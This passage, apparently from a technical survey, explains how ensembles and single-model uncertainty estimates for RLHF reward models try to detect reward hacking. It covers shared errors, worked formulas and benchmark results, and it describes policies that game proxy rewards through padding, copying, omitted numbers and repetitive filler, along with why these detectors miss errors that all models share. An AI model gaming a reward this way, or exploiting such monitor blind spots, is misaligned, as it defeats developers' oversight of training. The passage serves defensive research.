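Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore add 3 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 2 from the score of every answer about tax without changing any of its predicted preferences. Models in an ensemble will generally learn different constants, so their raw scores can be far apart even if they rank the answers to each prompt identically.

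Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small training penalty on the square of r(preferred) + r(rejected), which pulls the average of the two rewards towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same penalty and warns that developers often overlook it.

Gleave and Irving avoided the problem by measuring the spread of the members' predicted probabilities that one summary beats another, since the constant cancels out. But probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1. If one member scores a response 4.6 points above the alternative and another scores it 9.2 points above, they predict win probabilities of 99% and 99.99%, so their disagreement almost disappears. This matters for reward hacking because hacked responses tend to have very high scores.

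Zhai and colleagues observed that ensemble members can also differ in how widely their scores range. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) standardise each model's scores with a mean and scale estimated on separate data, but they note that this does not remove the constants that vary by prompt.

Reward models also disagree for reasons other than these constants. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten heads on one copy of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The variance of the heads' scores for preferred benchmark answers averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about two points. The heads also disagreed substantially about the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, which doesn't change when a head adds the same constant to both.

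### A five-member example

Suppose that five reward models score three answers to one prompt. To remove the constants, take each model's average score for the starting model's answers to that prompt and subtract it from all of that model's scores. Here the five averages are 0, 2, −1, 4 and 1. The spread of the K adjusted scores is their standard deviation:

spread = √( sum over members of (score − mean)² / (K − 1) )

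| Answer | Adjusted scores | Mean | Spread | Spread of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 1.3, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| Strange | 3.0, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| Padded | 2.0, 2.3, 1.9, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.16 | 2.1 |

For the strange answer, the deviations from the mean are 1.6, −0.9, 0.1, −1.9 and 1.1. Their squares add up to 8.2. Dividing by 4 gives 2.05, whose square root is 1.43. That is six times the spread for the ordinary answer, although the strange answer has the higher mean. Without the adjustment, the ordinary answer appears more uncertain than the strange one.

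The padded answer has the highest mean and the lowest spread. If all five models overrate padding, an alarm based on disagreement will not go off.

Five scores also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If members' scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true spread runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. The average spread over a batch is much more reliable than the spread for one response. Some implementations, including Zhai and colleagues', divide by K instead of K − 1, which lowers every five-member spread by about 11%, so thresholds may not transfer between implementations.

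### Does the spread follow the error?

Gleave and Irving tested the premise directly, using comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and reward models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

In one experiment, selecting training comparisons by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed on them worked no better than selecting them at random. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 random comparisons and obtained the human label for the one with the most disagreement, until it had 4,096 labels. This should speed up learning if disagreement shows where a model lacks knowledge. A similar method had helped in about three-quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks in earlier work, where the reward models did not start from a pretrained language model.

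The selection rule could have caused that failure, or the comparisons could all have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate the error on every comparison exactly. The rank correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They describe the higher correlation as explaining about 13% of the variance.

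A large spread among the reward models' predictions is some evidence of a mistake, but weak evidence about any particular comparison. The average prediction of Gleave and Irving's ensemble was still well calibrated, so a well-calibrated average doesn't guarantee a useful spread. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

The test used summaries from an existing dataset. The spread of the ensemble's scores might work better for distinguishing ordinary responses from the much stranger ones that reinforcement learning can produce. On the other hand, the model used as ground truth was trained on the same human labels, so the test counted any bias in those labels as correct and could not penalise the ensemble for sharing it.

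Newer comparisons are a little more encouraging. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that, on three preference datasets, keeping the half of the samples with the lowest uncertainty generally gave more accurate reward predictions than keeping a random half. This held for ensembles and several other methods, but the size of the benefit varied between datasets and measures.

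*RewardUQ* found no consistently best method, and results depended heavily on the model from which the ensemble members started. Separate heads worked well on a model already trained as a reward model but poorly on a general-purpose one. Adapters were less sensitive to this choice. All of these tests used fixed datasets, with no policy optimising against the scores.

### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

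Eisenstein and colleagues tested their ensembles under optimisation pressure on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing conversations as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons. For the news task, the reward was a model's prediction of whether the article supported the summary.

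Five pretrained models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) were fine-tuned five times each, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The 3-billion-parameter Reddit models, for example, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The differences between these Reddit models appeared under optimisation. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they did not, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

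Best-of-64 sampling shows how much overscoring an ensemble can miss when its members differ only in fine-tuning seed. The reward model that picked the summaries gave its choices an average score of 2.88, against 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored the same choices at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. If the last score is the most accurate, the first model overrated its choices by 0.53 points, and comparing it with the models that shared its pretraining would have revealed less than half of that.

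They then used ensembles of five reward models as the reward. On the Reddit task, they used a larger reward model to compare the best-of-64 summaries with the starting model's. The win rate was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with the average of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with the average of five with different pretraining seeds. For best-of-32 on the assistant task, the corresponding rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

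The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, especially with small reward models. The table shows the larger model's score for the assistant after it was trained against 220-million-parameter reward models, at three strengths of KL penalty.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
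| Average of five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Quality eventually fell in every row as the penalty weakened, but with different pretraining seeds it fell later and much less. Larger reward models narrowed the gap. On the Reddit task with 3-billion-parameter models and the weakest penalty, the average of five reward models scored 2.37 with different pretraining seeds and 2.36 with different fine-tuning seeds, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

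The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation of the largest models with PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models, but the new evaluation also showed more hacking, with win rates that declined as the policy moved further from the starting model.

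These results are about averaging the models' scores, and are weaker evidence on whether the spread between scores can reveal reward hacking. Subtracting the spread from the average generally did no better than using the average alone, so the improvement may have come mostly from cancelling individual models' errors, with little added by knowing where the models disagreed.

Zhai and colleagues tracked the spread as a policy moved away from its starting model. With ordinary adapters, the spread rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50 nats, which made it hard to tell good responses from those of overoptimised policies at roughly 50 to 100 nats. With the added diversity term, it rose more gradually over the whole range. The gradual rise is better suited to an alarm, but a signal that simply rises with KL may add little to the KL curve a developer already has.

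### Hacks that the members shared

On the news task, ensembles helped only slightly, and it hardly mattered which seed varied. The reward was for avoiding unsupported statements, and all the policies learned the same easy solution of writing very short summaries. They also left out numbers, which removed the risk of getting one wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such shifts. Four are described above: the shorter summaries, the missing numbers, the lists and the doubled summary length. The fifth was copying. After training against the ensemble, the longest string of characters that a Reddit summary shared with its post was about twice as long as before. The labellers had slightly preferred summaries with more copying, and training greatly exaggerated that preference.

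Policies trained against individual members drifted in the same direction as the policy trained against the ensemble, which is evidence that the members share errors. Lists are a partial exception. Their frequency reached about 50% with the ensemble and with three of the five members, but not with the other two. Those two may have rewarded lists less, in which case the spread in scores could have given some warning. Eisenstein and colleagues did not report the spread for the hacked responses as a group, but they show one long, unhelpful reply that every member scored well.

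Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### What shared error does to the average and the spread

A simple model makes the problem precise. Suppose each member's error on a response has two independent parts: c, which is the same for all members, and u, which is different for each. With J members,

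variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected squared spread = Var(u)

Averaging over more reward models reduces the errors specific to each model, but not the error they all share. The spread of their scores reflects only the specific errors, because a shared error shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the first formula becomes

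variance of the average's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each of J reward models has error variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error never falls below ρσ², however large J is. Afrin and Shihab express the accuracy lost to correlation as an effective number of models, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate and cannot exceed 1/ρ.

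The table shows five ensemble members, each with a typical error of one point. The last column is the spread divided by √5, which is the error a developer would infer by assuming that the members' errors are independent.

| Correlation ρ | Effective members | Typical error of the average | Spread | Error inferred from the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
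| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

As the reward models' errors become more correlated, their average score becomes less accurate, but the spread of their scores shrinks and makes the average look more accurate. At a correlation of 0.9, the error inferred from the spread is about a seventh of the actual error.

No statistic can recover the members' shared error from their scores alone. Suppose that all members overrate flattery by half a point. Their scores would be the same if they were right and flattery did make an answer half a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version, that adding any amount to true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for training. As an ensemble grows, the policy optimised against its average approaches the best policy for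 true reward if the members have no shared bias, and the best policy for the biased average if they do.

Measured correlations are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models acting as judges, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. By the formula above, an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one. These were general-purpose models answering classification questions, so the figures may not carry over to reward models. Afrin and Shihab tested reward models and found that panels of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

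### Searching for the shared error

Afrin and Shihab also put a limit on how far best-of-n can exploit the ensemble's errors when it keeps the response with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the average's error. If large errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with that variance, and the members have no constant offset, then the expected overestimate of the chosen response is at most

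√( 2 × v × log n )

If each member has a typical error of one point and the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit for n = 1,000 responses is 3.7 points with one member, 2.9 with five and 2.6 with infinitely many. Adding members beyond five therefore lowers the limit only slightly. The expected loss in true quality, compared with choosing the best of the n responses, is at most twice the limit.

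The heavy-tailed rewards studied by Kwa and colleagues would violate the assumption about large errors. The result also covers a search in which later candidates depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved throughout. Reinforcement learning can break that condition by moving the policy to responses with larger errors, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not extend to a policy in training.

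The formula also requires an estimate of v, which requires an outside measure of quality. Noise in that measure looks the same as an error that all the members share. Two measures with unrelated noise would solve this. Afrin and Shihab tried this approach on school maths problems, with exact answers as one measure and a separate reward model as the other, but 80 problems were far too few for a useful guarantee. They estimate that such a guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

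The gain from an ensemble can be modest, as it was on the same maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and reward models picked one solution per problem. Averaging five reward models raised the share of correct picks from about 7% to 10%, with a confidence interval for the improvement of 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so the ensemble still failed to pick a correct solution for most of the problems that had one.

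### Spread that comes from initialisation

Shared error makes the spread too small, and the spread also depends on how the developer trained the members. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for two extreme cases.

In one example, a hidden coin flip sets the probability of a label at either 10% or 90% for a new type of input. The training data cover only another type of input and carry no information about the coin. A model trained on many random versions of this problem learns to predict 50%, the best prediction when the coin's outcome is unknown. Every well-trained ensemble member makes that prediction, so the members agree despite the uncertainty about the coin. In Young's experiment with eight small networks, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty from disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368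 throughout.

More data of the old type would not help either, but a single label for the new type would be informative. The same situation arises in RLHF when a policy develops a style of answer that is missing from the comparisons. More comparisons of the starting model's answers would not show how to score that style, so the developer would need labels on it.

Young's other case, linear models with more parameters than data points, is closer to an ordinary ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset. Training adjusts only the combinations of weights that affect predictions on the training data, and the rest keep their random initial values. On an unfamiliar input, the members disagree because of those initial values. Doubling the scale of the initial weights doubles the disagreement, although the data and the true uncertainty have not changed.

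Neither theorem describes a fine-tuned language model exactly, but the dependence on initialisation is a realistic concern. The head ensembles in *RewardUQ* include a training term that keeps each head close to its random starting point to preserve diversity. The developer chooses the strength of that term, which partly determines the spread.

In Young's linear case, the initial scale cancels out of the ratio between the spreads on two inputs. This suggests comparing an ensemble's spread on the policy's responses with its spread on the starting model's responses. An absolute threshold, such as one point, would have little meaning outside the ensemble used to calibrate it.

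### More diverse members and their cost

The natural response is to make the members more diverse, and the formula for the average's error supports this. At a correlation of 0.9, increasing the number of members from five to infinity lowers the typical error only from 0.96 to 0.95, while keeping five members and reducing the correlation to 0.5 lowers it to 0.77. The experiments with pretraining seeds also support greater diversity.

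Pretraining the reward models differently cannot correct a bias in the labels, such as a preference for flattery. Training each model on comparisons from a different group of labellers might expose such a bias, but the models would then also disagree because the groups' tastes differ, so high disagreement would no longer mean that the models lacked data.

Diverse ensembles also require a lot of compute and memory. Few developers would pretrain several large models just to make an ensemble more diverse, although Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models for others to use. Even without new pretraining, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that a conventional ensemble needs about three times the peak memory and training time of one adapter-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues used only three members with a 7-billion-parameter model and still could not run separate reward models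 during reinforcement learning, because they would have had to load all of them at once.

Reward models can share one language model and differ only in their output heads, which saves most of this memory. Banerjee and colleagues' ten heads fit in the 9.34 gigabytes of a single reward model, whereas ten separate models would have taken about 90. The heads had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. But heads on a frozen model all use the same internal representation of a response, so if that representation doesn't distinguish a padded answer from an informative one, none of the heads can. Averaging the members' weights into a single model takes even fewer resources to run, but it produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

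An alarm requires less computation than a penalty. A penalty needs every member's score for every response during training, whereas an alarm could use a few hundred saved responses from each checkpoint. The members could score these one after another on the same hardware, using only enough memory for one reward model, but the developer would still have to train them all.

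## Uncertainty estimates from a single reward model

A single reward model can also estimate uncertainty, which avoids the need to train and run an ensemble. The methods below measure different kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar exploits, while aleatoric uncertainty depends on how consistently people label the data.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Kind of uncertainty |
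|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer variance | A trained reward model and its internal representations of the training responses | A standard deviation for each score | Epistemic |
| Laplace approximation | Trained adapters and the curvature of the training loss | A standard deviation for each score | Epistemic |
| Mean–variance head | Ratings or comparisons, during training | A mean score and a variance | Mostly aleatoric |
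| Quantile head | Ratings, during training | Several quantiles of the score | Aleatoric |
| Dropout at test time | A model with a dropout layer, run many times | The spread of the repeated scores | Meant to be epistemic |

### The last layer as Bayesian linear regression

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, e. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Last-layer methods treat e as fixed and estimate how precisely the training data determine the weights.

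In Bayesian linear regression, every weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance 1/λ. Each training response then narrows the range of plausible weights. If the label noise has a variance of 1, the variance of a new response's score is

variance = eᵀ M⁻¹ e, where M = λI + sum over training responses of eᵢeᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and M records how much training data lies in each direction. If n training embeddings of length 1 all point the same way, a new embedding of length 1 in that direction has a variance of 1/(λ + n). In a direction with no data, the variance stays at 1/λ.

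Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, a for length and b for information, both relative to an average answer. Of 50 training answers, 49 are either long and informative (1, 1) or short and uninformative (−1, −1), and one is long and uninformative (1, −1). With λ = 2, both diagonal entries of M are 52 and the other two are 48. Inverting M gives

variance = 0.13a² + 0.13b² − 0.24ab

| New answer | Embedding | Variance | Standard deviation |
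|---|---|---|---|
| Long and informative | (1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Extremely long and informative | (3, 3) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Padded | (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Long answers and uninformative answers are both common in the training data, but few answers are both, so the padded answer's standard deviation is five times that of the informative answer. The standard deviation can flag the padded answer only if the embedding represents length and information separately. If a reward model places both answers at (1, 1), it will give them the same high score and the same low uncertainty.

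The labels do not appear in M. With the embeddings held fixed, reversing all the labels would change the weights but not the uncertainty. The estimate measures how much relevant data the reward model had, so it cannot reveal a bias in the labellers' choices.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) multiply this standard deviation by a constant to estimate uncertainty. They prove that, for an infinitely wide network that meets a technical condition, the gap between the estimated and true reward is, with high probability, at most this uncertainty estimate plus a second constant. They drop the second constant because it is the same for every response being compared. If it is large, though, a response with low estimated uncertainty can still have a large error.

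The method takes very little compute. The developer computes M⁻¹ only once. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, each estimate then takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs to process one token.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested the estimate with a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. They found that it tracked the gap between the two rewards better than ensembles of comparable size. This is encouraging for detection, although KL divergence would also track a gap that widens during training.

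### A Laplace approximation over adapters

The Laplace approximation extends the same idea beyond the last layer. The developer trains the reward model as usual and then measures how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. Sharp curvature means that the data determine a weight precisely. The method treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature matrix H. If g is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights, then

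variance of the score = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

With a single weight and a curvature of 25, the weight's standard deviation is 1/√25, or 0.2. If the score changes by three points per unit of weight, the score's standard deviation is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6.

For the last layer alone, the gradient is simply the embedding, so the formula has the same form as before. With Bradley–Terry training, however, H is built from the differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses:

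H = λI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) × (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. An even comparison has a weight of 0.25, and one that the model predicts with 99% confidence has a weight of about 0.01.

Anything two responses share, such as their topic, cancels out of the difference between their rewards. The reward for a response on an unusual topic can therefore have a high variance even if the reward model ranks answers on that topic well. A detector could avoid this false alarm by estimating the variance of the difference in reward between the policy's answer and the starting model's answer to the same prompt.

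Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the approximation to the low-rank adapters of a 70-million-parameter reward model. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training comparisons and score the results. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which allowed best-of-n sampling up to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats.

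The uncertainty penalty grew as n increased, which suggests that stronger selection picked responses with higher uncertainty. Subtracting the penalty also reduced overoptimisation. Because the gold model supplied the labels, the experiment tests only whether the method detects a lack of data.

Yang and colleagues also show a clear hack from a reinforcement-learning run. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy named none and repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The response received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9. An epistemic estimate ought to flag a response this strange, but they do not report the response's uncertainty.

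The approximation considers only weights near the trained solution. A quite different set of weights might fit the comparisons equally well but score the policy's responses differently, and an ensemble can reveal such differences. Yang and colleagues therefore combined the approximation with an ensemble, which improved results further. Their formula for the combined variance adds up the members' individual variances, treating the members as independent, but leaves out the spread between their scores.

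*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also treats the reward as a random quantity, but infers its distribution from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is used.

### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

A reward model can also learn to predict its own spread. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model a head that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings, with the loss for a normal distribution:

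loss = log σ + (rating − μ)² / (2σ²)

For a group of similar responses, the best σ² is the average squared distance between the ratings and μ. If five people all rate an answer 2, the best σ² is 0. If they rate it 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the mean is still 2, but the best σ² is 3.2. The head learns to predict this variance from the text.

The predicted variance depends heavily on the choice of loss. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. The expected penalty is (μ − rating)² + σ², so training shrinks σ for every input, and it fell to around 0.01. This version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 91.7 for the other loss when both started from the same reward model. They still used the other loss to study uncertainty, because its variances continued to describe the ratings.

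A reward model can also learn a variance from preference comparisons. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a normal distribution of rewards and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both distributions. If the preferred response's mean reward is two points higher and there is no variance, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 88%. If the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of 2, that probability falls to 77%. When the model orders a pair wrongly by two points, the same variance raises the probability of the recorded choice from 12% to 23%. Since training tries to raise this probability, it lowers the variance on pairs that the model orders correctly and raises it on pairs that it orders wrongly.

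*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this broader family. But the extra flexibility makes the variance hard to estimate. A lead of about 1.2 points with no variance also gives 77%, so a single comparison cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Sun and colleagues do not use σ itself as the uncertainty. They argue that a response with a wide distribution can still be clearly better or worse than others, so they measure how much its distribution overlaps with those of other responses:

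overlap = √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) × exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. It is a questionable alarm for reward hacking. Suppose most responses have a reward distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a hacked one has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The hacked response's overlap with an ordinary one is about 0.15, so it counts as much more certain, even though its standard deviation is twice as large. The overlap could still work as a penalty, and it gave better training results than σ.

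### Quantile heads

A normal distribution describes ratings badly when raters are divided. If half of them give an answer 0 and half give it 1, the fitted distribution is centred at 0.5, a rating that nobody gave. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) avoids this by predicting quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of ratings fall below.

The loss for a quantile τ multiplies the error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount. A small increase in the prediction lowers the loss by 0.9 per point for each rating above it and raises the loss by 0.1 per point for each rating below it, so the loss is lowest when exactly 10% of ratings are above the prediction.

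Dorka used the embeddings from a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model to fit 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes. A small network then weights the attributes based on the prompt. The combined model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts single values.

The model combines attributes by averaging their quantiles, which can hide a conflict between them. The paper calls the result a mixture, but averaging quantiles does not preserve separate peaks. If an answer's score is certain to be 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, equal weights make every combined quantile 0.5, so the output shows no spread. Dorka also used the quantiles to train a more cautious policy, but evaluated it with the same quantiles, so the result cannot show whether the policy had learned to exploit them.

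### Where people disagree and where a policy exploits

Dorka states that the quantiles model aleatoric uncertainty, and Lou and colleagues say the same of their predicted variance. On responses similar to the training data, both mostly reflect how much the ratings vary. A poem that doesn't exploit the reward model can therefore have a high variance if raters are evenly divided over it.

Sun and colleagues show how such an estimate follows the labels by reversing a growing share of them in the training comparisons. Their uncertainty estimate rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preferences. A measure of aleatoric uncertainty should behave this way, but consistently wrong labels therefore produce a confident reward model. The policy could then exploit the error without raising the estimate.

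On an unfamiliar response, the predicted variance is an extrapolation, just like the predicted mean, and the training losses don't make it rise there. It might rise anyway, and both papers report that it does, but their tests are weak evidence about reward hacking.

Lou and colleagues compared responses from the training data with answers to random multiplication questions, for which the variance was much larger. Multiplication looks very different from ordinary conversation, so almost any measure of novelty could separate the two. The three example answers in their appendix are all correct, so a high variance from the head on them reflects an unfamiliar topic rather than an undeserved score. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they added an ensemble of three such models and used the largest gap between their scores.

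Sun and colleagues compared ordinary chat with datasets of mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. They found higher uncertainty on the specialised datasets, while an ensemble's estimates were about the same across all the datasets. But they computed a dataset's uncertainty as the average overlap between the scores of its responses, so a dataset whose answers are all equally good would have high uncertainty even with a perfect reward model. The chat benchmark consisted of pairs that their model ordered correctly 96% of the time, so the scores for its responses were probably well separated.

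The evidence is better for using a variance head to filter ordinary data. Lou and colleagues found that predictions with lower uncertainty were more accurate on 2,000 held-out prompts. This could simply be because people agree more about the low-uncertainty pairs.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. If dropout is left on after training, the reward model works like an ensemble made from one set of weights, and its score for the same response varies from pass to pass. The spread of these scores serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

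For a reward model with a linear last layer, the spread has a simple formula. If dropout removes each embedding entry with probability q and scales up the rest to keep the average score unchanged, then

variance = q/(1 − q) × sum over entries of (weight × entry)²

Suppose q = 0.1 and the score is 4. If one entry supplies the whole score, the standard deviation is 1.33. If 16 entries supply a quarter of a point each, it is 0.33. The estimate could therefore flag a hack that relies on a single feature, but it would also flag a good answer whose score does. The formula does not include the amount of training data, and the developer's choice of q sets the scale of the estimate.

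*RewardUQ* tests a version that uses the reward implied by a DPO-trained language model instead of a separate reward head. It applies 20 random dropout patterns just before the layer that predicts the next token. Each pattern changes the probability of every token in the response, so the formula above does not describe this set-up exactly.

### How RewardUQ measures accuracy and calibration

Most of these papers test one method on data selected for that paper. *RewardUQ* compares four under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters, DPO with dropout, and a Bayesian linear head based on the last-layer formula. It leaves out mean–variance and quantile heads on the grounds that the Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for randomness in people's choices, leaving only epistemic uncertainty in the reward.

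Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty u, and the benchmark uses them to build the interval score ± βu. A comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. For example, with β = 2, scores of 3 and 1 that each have an uncertainty of 0.4 give intervals of 2.2 to 3.8 and 0.2 to 1.8, so the comparison is confident. If both uncertainties were 0.8, the intervals would overlap and the comparison would not count as confident.

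The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts confidently and correctly. The confident-false rate, which more closely resembles reward hacking, is the share it predicts confidently but wrongly. Both rates depend on β, which was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

*RewardUQ* combines the two rates in a ranking score. If T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them, then

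ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

The table applies the formula to three imaginary reward models, each of which gets 80 of 100 comparisons right.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy when confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always confident | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Cautious | 40 | 4 | 91% | 0.37 |
| Selective | 60 | 5 | 92% | 0.58 |

The always-confident model beats the cautious one even though its uncertainty estimate carries no information. A high ranking score is therefore not enough to show that a method's uncertainty estimates identify its errors. The benchmark partly guards against this by requiring reasonable calibration when selecting each method's training settings.

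The expected calibration error groups comparisons by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome across groups. If the model predicts 90% for a group of 200 comparisons and gets 160 right, that group's gap is 10 percentage points. This measure uses only the predicted probabilities, so it does not test u. Even a model that always predicted 50% would have zero error, because the test includes every comparison in both orders.

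A related measure, the expected bound calibration error, does use the intervals. It converts them into upper and lower bounds on the preference probability and penalises cases where the observed frequency falls outside them, so very wide bounds are rarely penalised. Neither calibration measure shows whether the uncertainty estimate is higher for bad responses than for good ones.

### What RewardUQ found

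The researchers trained mainly on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons. To check whether the results depended on the data, they repeated the training on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and 273,000 from Tulu 3. They tested everything on RewardBench. They started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. They tried the adapter ensemble and the dropout method only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require.

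Model size and initialisation mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. Both methods did much better when they started from a Skywork model, since neither can change the embedding. Most earlier papers started from general-purpose models, so their results may understate what these methods can do.

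Starting from a Skywork model also makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. The Bayesian head computes it from the new comparisons alone, while the embeddings depend much more on the earlier 26 million. The head could therefore assign high uncertainty to a response that resembles many of those earlier examples, or low uncertainty to one that exploits a bias learned from them.

Larger models were more accurate, but the ranking scores improved less and less with size. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since confident-false predictions declined more slowly than confident-true ones increased. Calibration was mostly reasonable, with expected calibration errors typically below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. However, the bound error rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model.

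*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates only on held-out preference pairs. It leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from other factors that affect a training run. This is a sensible way to compare estimators, but a detector also needs to be tested on responses from an optimised policy. Suppose a reward model confidently gives its highest scores to a bad 2% of the starting model's responses. A random test sample would contain few of these responses, so the average metrics would look good, but best-of-100 sampling would choose one about 87% of the time.

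## Lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain

An uncertainty estimate can prevent reward hacking only if it changes the policy's training signal. The usual method lowers the proxy reward by an amount that grows with the uncertainty, so a response earns a high reward only if its score is both high and reliable. Researchers call this pessimism, a term from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its guesses.

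### Mean, worst case and variance penalty

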